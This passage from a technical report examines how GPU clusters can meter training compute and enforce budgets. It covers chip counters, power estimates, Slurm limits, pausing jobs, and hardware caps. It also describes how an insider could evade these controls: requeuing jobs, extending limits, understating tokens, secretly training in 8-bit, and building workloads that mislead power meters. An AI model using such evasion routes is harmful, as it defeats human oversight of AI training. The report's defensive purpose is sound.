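OFU doesn't count arithmetic outside the tensor cores, but this hardly matters for language models because nearly all their operations are matrix multiplications. A job that avoided the tensor cores would also be very slow, since the H100's ordinary cores can do only 256 FLOP per cycle on each multiprocessor, a sixteenth of the tensor cores' 16-bit rate. Even at full speed for 30 days, the ordinary cores of 4,096 H100s would perform only about 7×10^23 FLOP, a seventh of the threshold.

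### Accuracy in controlled tests

Pedersen and colleagues checked OFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, each running for five minutes on an H100 or a GB200. They calculated the true number of operations from the matrix sizes. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the chip and the number format.

Most readings were too high. Software pads matrices to fill tiles of a fixed size, so the chip does somewhat more arithmetic than the job needs. After a correction for padding, 95% to 100% of the tests were within 2 points. But the correction requires a separate profiling pass over each multiplication, which would be awkward on someone else's running job. The uncorrected error is therefore more relevant to metering.

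For 16-bit arithmetic on the H100, that error averaged 1.9 percentage points. One point of utilization over the example job's 30 days is 1.05×10^23 FLOP, so an overestimate of 1.9 points would add 2.0×10^23 FLOP, or about 5%, to a total of 4.2×10^24.

### Agreement on 608 real jobs

The same team compared OFU with the utilization that training programs reported for 608 jobs on H100s in August and September 2025. The correlation across all 608 jobs was 0.53. The team's headline figure of 0.78 covers 526 jobs and excludes the 82 whose programs had miscounted their operations. Excluding them is defensible because the team traced the miscounts to errors in the training software.

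A high correlation doesn't make a meter accurate, because a meter that always read half the true value would still have a correlation of 1. The size of the differences is more informative. The two measures had almost the same average over all the jobs, 25.1% and 25.0%, but they differed by 6.2 percentage points on a typical job. Even without the 82 miscounted jobs, they differed by more than 10 points on one job in six. For the example job, 10 points is 1.05×10^24 FLOP, which is more than the gap of 0.8×10^24 FLOP between its estimate and the threshold.

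Agreement was better on large jobs. The table shows every group with at least 768 GPUs.

| GPUs | Jobs | Average reported utilization | Average difference from OFU | Difference as a share of reported utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 points | 7% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 points | 12% |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 points | 2% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 points | 11% |
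| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 points | 11% |

On a job at 13.6% utilization, a difference of 1.5 percentage points changes the total by 11%. The same relative difference on the example job would be about 0.46×10^24 FLOP. The nine largest jobs had almost identical utilization, so they may all belong to one run. These are also differences between two imperfect meters, neither of which gives the true total.

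The study also reports that training on a collection of NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% utilization over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% it describes as healthy. This average came from the programs' own reports, and only about a fifth of workloads reported their utilization at the time. It is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the fleet and doesn't justify assuming that a particular large job will run at 20%.

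### The job that reported 54%

In one job whose compute was miscounted, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained on 288 GPUs. The job's program reported 54.27% utilization, which made it look like one of the most efficient jobs in the fleet, but its OFU was 25.58%. The software overcounted the experts' work because it assumed each token's vector had 2,048 numbers, when the model had shortened it to 512 before sending it to the experts.

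According to the paper, the mistake inflated the count about threefold, but 54.27% is only 2.1 times OFU. The threefold figure compares 54.27% with the program's utilization after the team corrected the formula, which was 18.45% (54.27 / 18.45 is 2.9). The counters therefore read 39% above the corrected figure, a gap the paper doesn't explain. Padding and recomputation may account for some of it, because OFU includes both.

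If a cluster had metered this job by its original report, a budget of 5×10^24 FLOP would have appeared to run out after 1.7×10^24 FLOP of actual compute, or after 3.6×10^24 with OFU. Both errors are cautious because they overstate the compute used, but either would interrupt an honest user's job before it reached its budget.

Program reports can also be too low. For a video model trained on 256 GB200s, the program reported 26% utilization while OFU was 34%, because the program's formula left out recomputation. Including it raised the reported figure to 33%. But under an approval rule that excludes recomputation, 26% was the right number and OFU was almost a third too high. An operator who meters with OFU needs to know which jobs recompute their activations, or accept that those jobs will use up their budgets early.

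### From utilization to a running total

To get cumulative FLOP, the cluster multiplies each OFU reading by the chip's peak rate and the length of the interval, then adds up the results over all chips and intervals:

C = Σ OFU × H × Δt

With 4,096 H100s running at 40% of peak throughput, each 30-second interval adds 4.9×10^19 FLOP. A 30-day job has 86,400 intervals, which total 4.2×10^24 FLOP. The hardware averages tensor activity over at most 30 seconds, so the cluster should read it at least that often. Clock readings are momentary samples, but the noise they add is negligible, at most about 0.2 points in a 50-minute test.

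Unlike H, OFU doesn't depend on the number format, because it measures how busy the tensor cores are. An OFU of 40% for 30 days corresponds to 4.2×10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic but 8.4×10^24 in 8-bit, which is well over the threshold. If the tensor cores spend half their active time on each format, the total is 6.3×10^24.

The counters only partly distinguish the number formats a job uses. The newer NVIDIA interface that Wassermann and colleagues used separates tensor activity into integer, double-precision and half-precision work, but their list of counters has no separate entry for 8-bit floating point.

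When Pedersen and colleagues monitored a run that mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, they calculated an effective peak rate as

P = Σ F_i / Σ (F_i / P_i)

F_i is the number of FLOP in format i, and P_i is the peak rate for that format. In a run that used 6,144 GB200s for 711 hours, about as long as the example job, OFU and the program's report agreed within 1 percentage point on average. But the formula requires the number of FLOP in each format, which the counters don't supply. If the cluster can't verify the mix of formats, it has to assume that all the FLOP were in the fastest one, which would double the metered total for a job that really ran in 16-bit on H100s.

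AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide* describes a more direct way to measure compute on Amazon's Trainium chips, using a tool that reports floating-point operations per second for each core. In a separate profiling tool, AWS distinguishes raw FLOP from adjusted FLOP, which counts each 8-bit operation as half an operation because it takes half as long. If an approval rule treats all formats alike, the raw figure is the right one to compare with the threshold. An 8-bit job of 8.4×10^24 raw FLOP would appear as 4.2×10^24 adjusted FLOP and stay below the threshold.

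Any of these readings can also go missing. On NVIDIA chips, anyone with the right access can pause counter collection, for example to use another profiling tool, which leaves the readings blank. A meter that treats blanks as zero would miss all the compute the job used during the pause. Counting blank periods at the peak rate is safer, but a day without readings would then add 3.5×10^23 FLOP to the example's total instead of 1.4×10^23.

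### Estimating operations from power draw

A meter on the power supply doesn't depend on any software the user can access. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how to estimate compute by multiplying the energy the chips use by the number of operations they perform per joule. The energy is fairly easy to measure, but the operations per joule are much less certain.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and 1.9 with the values being multiplied. In 16-bit arithmetic, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so one kilowatt-hour could correspond to between 1.6×10^18 and 3.3×10^18 FLOP. The tests included extreme cases such as multiplying zeros, so ordinary training probably varies less. The paper concludes that power readings alone only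 weakly constrain an operator trying to hide compute.

A 2026 experiment tested how accurately an estimator could predict the FLOP used in ordinary training. The researcher trained small language models on two V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, in 88 configurations that varied in features such as model size, sequence length and batch size. The estimator learned from two thirds of the configurations and predicted the FLOP of the rest, and the researcher repeated this with 200 random splits. PyTorch's operation counter supplied the true totals.

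A simple linear formula using power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding memory activity and the traffic between the two GPUs raised the formula's median error to 15.1%. The best estimator, a small neural network using all three signals, had a median error of 10.4%. On workloads designed to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst case under-reported the total by 41%. With an error that large, a meter would show 5×10^24 FLOP when the job had already used 8.5×10^24.

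Even the benign results came from favorable conditions, because all 88 configurations used 16-bit arithmetic and kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time, as measured by nvidia-smi. The median error was 10.4%, so half of the errors were larger than that.

Enskat and Wiesner's August 2026 study covers more hardware, but it predicts power from utilization rather than the reverse. They did almost 3,000 single-GPU training runs across six types of GPU. A straight line fitted to each type predicted its power with an average error of 3.5% to 13.7%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, measured on the same data used for the fit.

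Estimating utilization from power magnifies the error, because a chip draws a lot of power even when it does little arithmetic. The A100 averaged 189 watts at 0.4% utilization with a batch size of 1, and 307 watts at 28.1% with a batch size of 128. On the line fitted to that chip, each percentage point of utilization corresponds to about 4.5 watts. The A100's average power error of 11% is about 34 watts at the larger batch size, or 7.5 points of utilization, which is more than a quarter of the true figure. The 1% fit would be much more accurate, but the cluster would need the job's number format and batch size to use it.

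The sensors are a smaller problem. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found that the built-in sensor on A100s and H100s sampled power for only 25% of the running time. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), NVIDIA added instantaneous readings in a May 2023 driver update, but the sampling is still too slow for short programs. Over a month of repetitive training steps, most of the sampling error should average out. Enskat and Wiesner also found that the built-in readings on two types of GPU closely matched an external meter's, apart from the constant power draw of the rest of the server.

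### From two GPUs to thousands

Tests on one or two GPUs leave out most of the communication in a large job, and GPUs use power even while waiting for data from each other. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024) found that, in experiments with up to 2,048 H100s, FLOP/s per GPU fell as the cluster grew, while power per GPU stayed roughly constant. An estimator calibrated on a small machine would therefore tend to overestimate the compute of a large job.

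A power meter could also miss a large increase in computing speed. At 2,048 GPUs, splitting individual layers across chips raised the number of tokens processed per second by 53%, while average power rose by only 30 watts per GPU, about 4% of an H100's 700-watt limit. If the example job sped up by 53% in this way, its utilization would rise from 40% to 61%, enough to cross the threshold within 30 days, but its power draw would barely change.

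Using more GPUs doesn't remove a calibration error, because every chip in a training job runs the same program. An estimator that is 10% too low for that program will be 10% too low for the whole job. If the errors were independent, a 10% error on each of 4,096 chips would produce an error of less than 0.2% in their total. The operator would need to calibrate the estimator on large jobs with known totals, and repeat this when the chips or the training software change.

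The table compares the four meters on the example job, assuming it really uses 4.2×10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic over 30 days. The counter range is based on the largest relative difference among the groups of large jobs, and the power range is based on the lowest median error from the two V100s.

| Meter | What the cluster has to trust | Likely reading (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Program's report | The user's code and its formula | 4.2×10^24 if both are right |
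| Counters on the chip | The number format and the software that reads the counters | 3.7×10^24 to 4.7×10^24 |
| Power draw | The calibration and the number format | 3.8×10^24 to 4.6×10^24, if small tests carry over |
| Allocated time × peak rate | The number format | 1.05×10^25 |

Although counters and power have similar ranges, counters are the better basis for a running total, with the program's report as a cross-check. Pedersen and colleagues tested counters on jobs larger than the example, whereas nobody in these studies estimated FLOP from power on more than two GPUs.

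Comparing the two can also reveal the number format. If the program's token count implies 1.62×10^18 FLOP/s on 4,096 H100s but OFU is only 20%, the chips' effective peak must be about 1,979×10^12 FLOP/s, the 8-bit rate. This works only if the user reports the token count honestly. If a user secretly trained in 8-bit and reported half the tokens, both meters would show half the true total. Allocated time multiplied by the 8-bit peak would still be an upper limit on the compute the job had used.

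## What should happen when a running job reaches its limit?

Metering keeps a run within its compute budget only if a person or the system acts on the readings. The cluster can warn the user and the approvers, refuse to extend the job, pause it at its next checkpoint, or kill it immediately. Warnings and blocked extensions have almost no downside, so they can apply to every large job. Deciding whether to pause or kill a job that has used up its budget is harder.

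When a job is paused, its program saves a checkpoint, exits and frees its accelerators until the approvers let the job resume. An insider can write a program that ignores the request to pause, so the scheduler should kill the job if it is still running after a set deadline.

### Slurm at the time limit

When a job reaches its time limit, Slurm sends its processes SIGTERM, a signal to exit. A program can ignore this signal, or catch it and use the remaining time to save its work. Slurm then sends SIGKILL, which no program can ignore, after a delay that is 30 seconds by default, according to SchedMD. That is barely enough for a large model, since saving a checkpoint took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds on the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*. Users can request an earlier signal, and the sample script in the University of Utah's *Automatic Job Requeuing (Checkpointing)* sets it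 to arrive 60 seconds before the limit.

Administrators can also let jobs overrun with the OverTimeLimit setting, which adds a fixed number of minutes to every job's limit. The default is zero, but Slurm accepts values up to 65,533 minutes (about 45 days) or no limit. The ceiling estimate has to include this extra time. For the example job in 16-bit arithmetic, an extra hour adds at most 0.3% of the threshold, while 45 days would more than double the ceiling.

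Slurm can email the user when a job reaches 50%, 80% and 90% of its time limit, according to SchedMD's manual page for `scontrol`, Slurm's control command. In the example, those emails would go out on days 15, 24 and 27. But Slurm sends them only if the user requests them, and they track time rather than compute, so the approvers need their own alert from the meter.

### Slurm at a GPU-minute limit

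Slurm kills running jobs at a GPU-minute limit only if the "safe" setting is off. Slurm's *acct policy*, part of the scheduler's source code, calculates a job's use as

GPU-minutes = GPUs × (minutes since the job started − minutes suspended)

When a group reaches its limit, Slurm kills all of the group's running jobs that use GPUs, and no new GPU jobs can start. If a training run used up the group's budget, the team would lose its evaluation jobs too, so a large run should have its own account or QOS.

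The developer has to accept either that a lowered limit won't stop a running job ("safe" on) or that a job may start without enough budget to finish ("safe" off). The setting applies to the whole cluster, so the developer can't use one mode for training jobs and the other for everything else.

"Safe" is probably the better default for an approval rule, because Slurm already ensures before launch that the job fits within its GPU-minutes. But this mode can't respond to a compute meter's reading or to someone changing their mind. For that, the developer needs a separate service with administrator rights that can cancel a job or shorten its time limit. Slurm enforces the time limit in both modes.

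Slurm applies a shortened time limit even to a job that is already running. In *Decreasing time limit of running jobs (notification)*, Syed (2023), an administrator, describes trying to raise a job's limit to 16 days but typing 16 hours instead, after which Slurm killed the job without notice. A service that changes time limits should therefore reject any limit shorter than the time the job has already run, unless the approvers want to kill the job.

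It is less clear what happens to running jobs when someone lowers a GPU-minute limit with "safe" off. SchedMD says in its manual that Slurm doesn't cancel running jobs to satisfy a lowered limit, but the code appears to compare each job with the current limit, so Slurm would kill any job that exceeds it. A developer that relies on either behavior should test it on its own version of Slurm.

### Who can extend a job?

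In Slurm, a job's owner can lower its time limit while it runs, but only an operator or administrator can raise it. SchedMD's staff demonstrated this in *timelimit beyond 10 days for single job*, a support ticket opened by Eranna (2023). When an ordinary user tried to extend a one-hour job to two hours, Slurm rejected the change. An administrator then made the same change, even though the partition's maximum was one hour. A single administrator can therefore take any job past its approved limit.

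Slurm prevents ordinary users from extending their own jobs mainly to keep the queue fair. In *Feature request*, Chacko (2015) asked for an option to allow it, because Slurm killed long genomics jobs whenever staff didn't respond to an extension request in time. Moe Jette of SchedMD warned that a user could declare a short time limit, start early through backfilling, and then extend the job at will.

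The same trick would get around a cap on GPU-hours. The example job could request 14 days, pass the check, and then have its limit extended to 30. Jette also offered a small patch that lets users change their own jobs' time limits without restriction. On a cluster with that patch, the ceiling estimate is no longer an upper bound on the compute a job can use.

An extension should go through the same check as an increase in the number of GPUs. None of Slurm's permission levels requires two people to agree, so the developer could give the only credentials that can extend large jobs to a service that acts only when several approvers have signed.

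### Requeued and suspended jobs

A time limit applies to one start of a job. If Slurm requeues the job, its script later runs again from the beginning with a new time allowance. Slurm allows requeuing by default, and a job's owner can requeue it without an administrator's help.

The University of Utah's guide uses requeuing to run jobs for longer than a partition's maximum time. As in the chain of jobs that trained Apertus, the program saves a checkpoint when Slurm signals that time is running out. But here the program then exits with a code that means "not finished", and the script requeues the job under the same ID. The script has to do this because Slurm can requeue a job displaced by a higher-priority one, but not one that runs out of time, as the German research center DESY's *Automatic-job-requeue* explains.

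Suppose the example job requests 14 days on 4,096 H100s, just within the 16-bit cap, and then requeues itself. Each round can use at most 4.9×10^24 FLOP, and at 40% utilization it uses 2.0×10^24, so the run crosses the threshold in its third round. Slurm's per-job limit on GPU-minutes doesn't prevent this, because it counts only the GPU-minutes since the job's most recent start.

A check at submission also misses a job's earlier rounds, because Slurm doesn't call the submission plugin again when it requeues a job, as Rémi Palancher (2026) explained in a post about a quota tool on the Slurm users' mailing list. The group limit does count the earlier rounds if administrators have turned off the decay of old usage. SchedMD's staff confirmed in a ticket from ARC Admins (2020), *Job charge for requeued jobs*, that Slurm charges for all the time a job used before a requeue.

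The developer can close this gap by running the check every time a job starts, for example in a prolog script, which Slurm runs before launching a job. It could also forbid requeuing for large jobs, but then a job ended by a hardware failure would stay stopped until someone resubmitted it.

Slurm's suspend command is a poor way to pause a training job. It freezes the program in memory, and the time spent suspended doesn't count towards the job's time limit. The model would probably still occupy the GPUs' memory, so other jobs could make little use of those GPUs.

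A suspended job can also be lost if its machine reboots. In *Suspending jobs and resuming*, Ratnasamy (2024) described resuming suspended jobs after rebooting the machines, and asked whether this had reset their time limits. Another user replied that a reboot destroys a suspended job's state, so the jobs had started new runs. Saving a checkpoint and exiting avoids both problems.

### How far past the limit can the job run?

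At 40% utilization, the example job uses about 5.8×10^21 FLOP an hour, or 0.12% of the threshold. The table gives the overshoot if the job keeps running after it reaches its limit.

| Delay before the job stops | Overshoot at 40% utilization | Overshoot at the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds (one meter reading) | 0.001% of the threshold | 0.002% |
| 1 hour | 0.12% | 0.29% |
| 2.2 hours (a typical checkpoint interval in *From Detection to Recovery*) | 0.26% | 0.65% |
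| 1 day | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| 3 days (a long weekend) | 8.4% | 21% |

It hardly matters whether the meter reports every 30 seconds or every hour. An inaccurate meter is much worse than a slow one, since an 11% error is equivalent to running for four extra days. Approvers are the slowest part of the process, so the request has to reach them before the budget runs out. If they need d days to decide and the job uses r FLOP a day, the alert should go out when the total reaches

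B − d·r

where B is the budget. With a budget of 5×10^24 FLOP and five days for a decision, the alert goes out at 4.3×10^24 FLOP, or 86% of the budget, if utilization stays at 40%. To leave five days even if the job speeds up to the 16-bit peak, the alert has to go out at 65%. That is early, but it only means that the approvers read the request about 12 days before a job at 40% utilization would have to stop.

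If the approvers haven't answered when the budget runs out, the job should pause. Letting it continue would make a slow reply count as approval, and an insider could exploit this by timing a run to reach its limit over a holiday.

### What does a halt cost?

A halt wastes the training done since the last checkpoint, the time needed to reload the model, and any time the accelerators stand idle while people decide what to do. *From Detection to Recovery* reports measurements from training a 102-billion-parameter model. The run saved a checkpoint every 1.4 to 3.3 hours, depending on the training phase, and lost an average of 0.98 hours of work in each of 23 abnormal stops. Loading the checkpoint and data after a restart took 33 minutes on average.

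The next table applies these times to the example job's 4,096 GPUs. The times may not carry over exactly, because loading time depends on the storage system as well as the number of GPUs.

| Event | GPU-hours lost | Share of the job's request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at a checkpoint, then reload | 2,300 | 0.08% |
| Immediate kill, average loss of work, then reload | 6,300 | 0.2% |
| Immediate kill just before a checkpoint is due (3.3-hour interval), then reload | 15,900 | 0.5% |
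| One day's wait with the accelerators reserved | 98,300 | 3.3% |

Waiting for a decision leaves the accelerators idle for far longer than stopping and restarting the job does. The scheduler can avoid most of that idle time by giving the accelerators to other jobs, although the paused job may then have to queue until 4,096 are free again. Holding them for an hour or two and then releasing them seems a fair compromise if the approvers have already seen the request.

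Stopping a large job once more for approval makes little difference, because it already has to recover from frequent failures. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints without slowing training, uses a failure rate of 2.0×10^-5 per GPU-hour, which Meta reported for its Llama 3 training. At that rate, a job on 4,096 GPUs fails about every 12 hours, or about 59 times in 30 days.

Restarts can fail or be slow, though. In *From Detection to Recovery*, only 4 of 12 series of automatic retries ended in a successful restart, and the median downtime with automatic retries was 1.9 hours. Those retries followed failures, often with faulty hardware still in the cluster, so a planned pause should be easier to recover from.

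Frequent failures also give honest users a reason to save checkpoints often, which makes pausing more precise. A standard formula for the best interval is

T = √(2·δ·M)

Here δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. With 30 seconds per save and 12.2 hours between failures, T is about 27 minutes. At 40% utilization, a job that saves this often and pauses at its next checkpoint overshoots by at most 0.05% of the threshold.

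Pausing the job is usually better than terminating it immediately, because the job loses no work and the overshoot is far smaller than the meter's error. The service could give the program 30 minutes to pause and kill it if it hasn't done so by then. In 16-bit arithmetic, that delay adds at most 0.15% of the threshold in extra compute. Immediate termination makes sense when the approvers already suspect the user.

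### Ethereum's gas limit

Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run small programs, has used a budget of this kind since 2015. Because it isn't always possible to tell in advance whether a program will stop, each user declares a limit in units called gas. Every operation uses a fixed amount, such as 3 gas for an addition and 5 for a multiplication, and the network subtracts these amounts from the limit as the program runs. If the program finishes within the limit, the user pays only for the gas it used. If the gas runs out first, the network stops the program and undoes its changes, but the user still pays for the gas.

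A training compute budget works much the same way, and an estimate that is too low mainly harms the person who made it.

The comparison fails in three respects. Gas is an exact count that every computer checking the transaction can reproduce, while a cluster's meter may be off by about 10%. Ethereum also has no approvers, so a user who runs out of gas can pay for another attempt with a higher limit. Such a limit is enough to stop runaway programs, which is its purpose, but it wouldn't restrain an insider using the company's compute.

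The third difference is that Ethereum undoes the work of a program that runs out of gas, whereas a halted training job leaves a checkpoint. A developer could likewise delete everything the job produced, but an honest user who made a poor estimate might then lose a month's work on 4,096 GPUs. Locking the checkpoint until the approvers decide is a more proportionate penalty.

### Does the stop come too late?

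The main objection to stopping jobs at a limit is that they have already used nearly all the permitted compute by then. If the example job stops at 5×10^24 FLOP, its model has already trained on about 11.9 trillion tokens, by the 6·P·D estimate. The insider then has a checkpoint of a model almost as capable as one trained slightly past the threshold. A check before launch would have prevented this, but a halt only prevents further training.

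This is true, but the rule already lets anyone train a model up to the threshold without approval. If the cluster stops an insider's job there, the insider has only a model that any user could have trained within the rule. If such a model is too dangerous for one person to train alone, the developer needs a lower threshold.

The stop also holds the user to the declared total if the developer sets the job's limit from that total instead of the threshold. Suppose the insider declares 7.2 trillion tokens, or 3.02×10^24 FLOP, to stay just below the review line. If the job stops at the declared total plus 15% for meter error, and the meter is right, it ends at about 3.5×10^24 FLOP instead of crossing the threshold. The insider can still understate the total, but the run will be smaller as a result.

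Stopping a job at its limit works only if the insider can't continue from the checkpoint elsewhere. The cluster can use the checkpoint's compute record to block other jobs from resuming it without approval. But the program could have sent a copy outside the company during training, which is a risk with approved runs too, so the developer also needs to control where large jobs can send data.

### Caps built into the chips

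Someone who controls the scheduler can override its limits, and several researchers have proposed putting the limit in the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the accelerator, that would monitor how the accelerator is used and could enforce a limit on training compute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building many small security circuits into each chip to block its use without a valid cryptographic license. A license for a limited amount of work would act as a compute budget.

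Both papers describe designs rather than products, and the designs would require changes to future chips. NVIDIA publicly opposed kill switches in its GPUs in August 2025, arguing that they would create security weaknesses. Inside a company, a hardware cap would mainly add protection against administrators who can override the scheduler.
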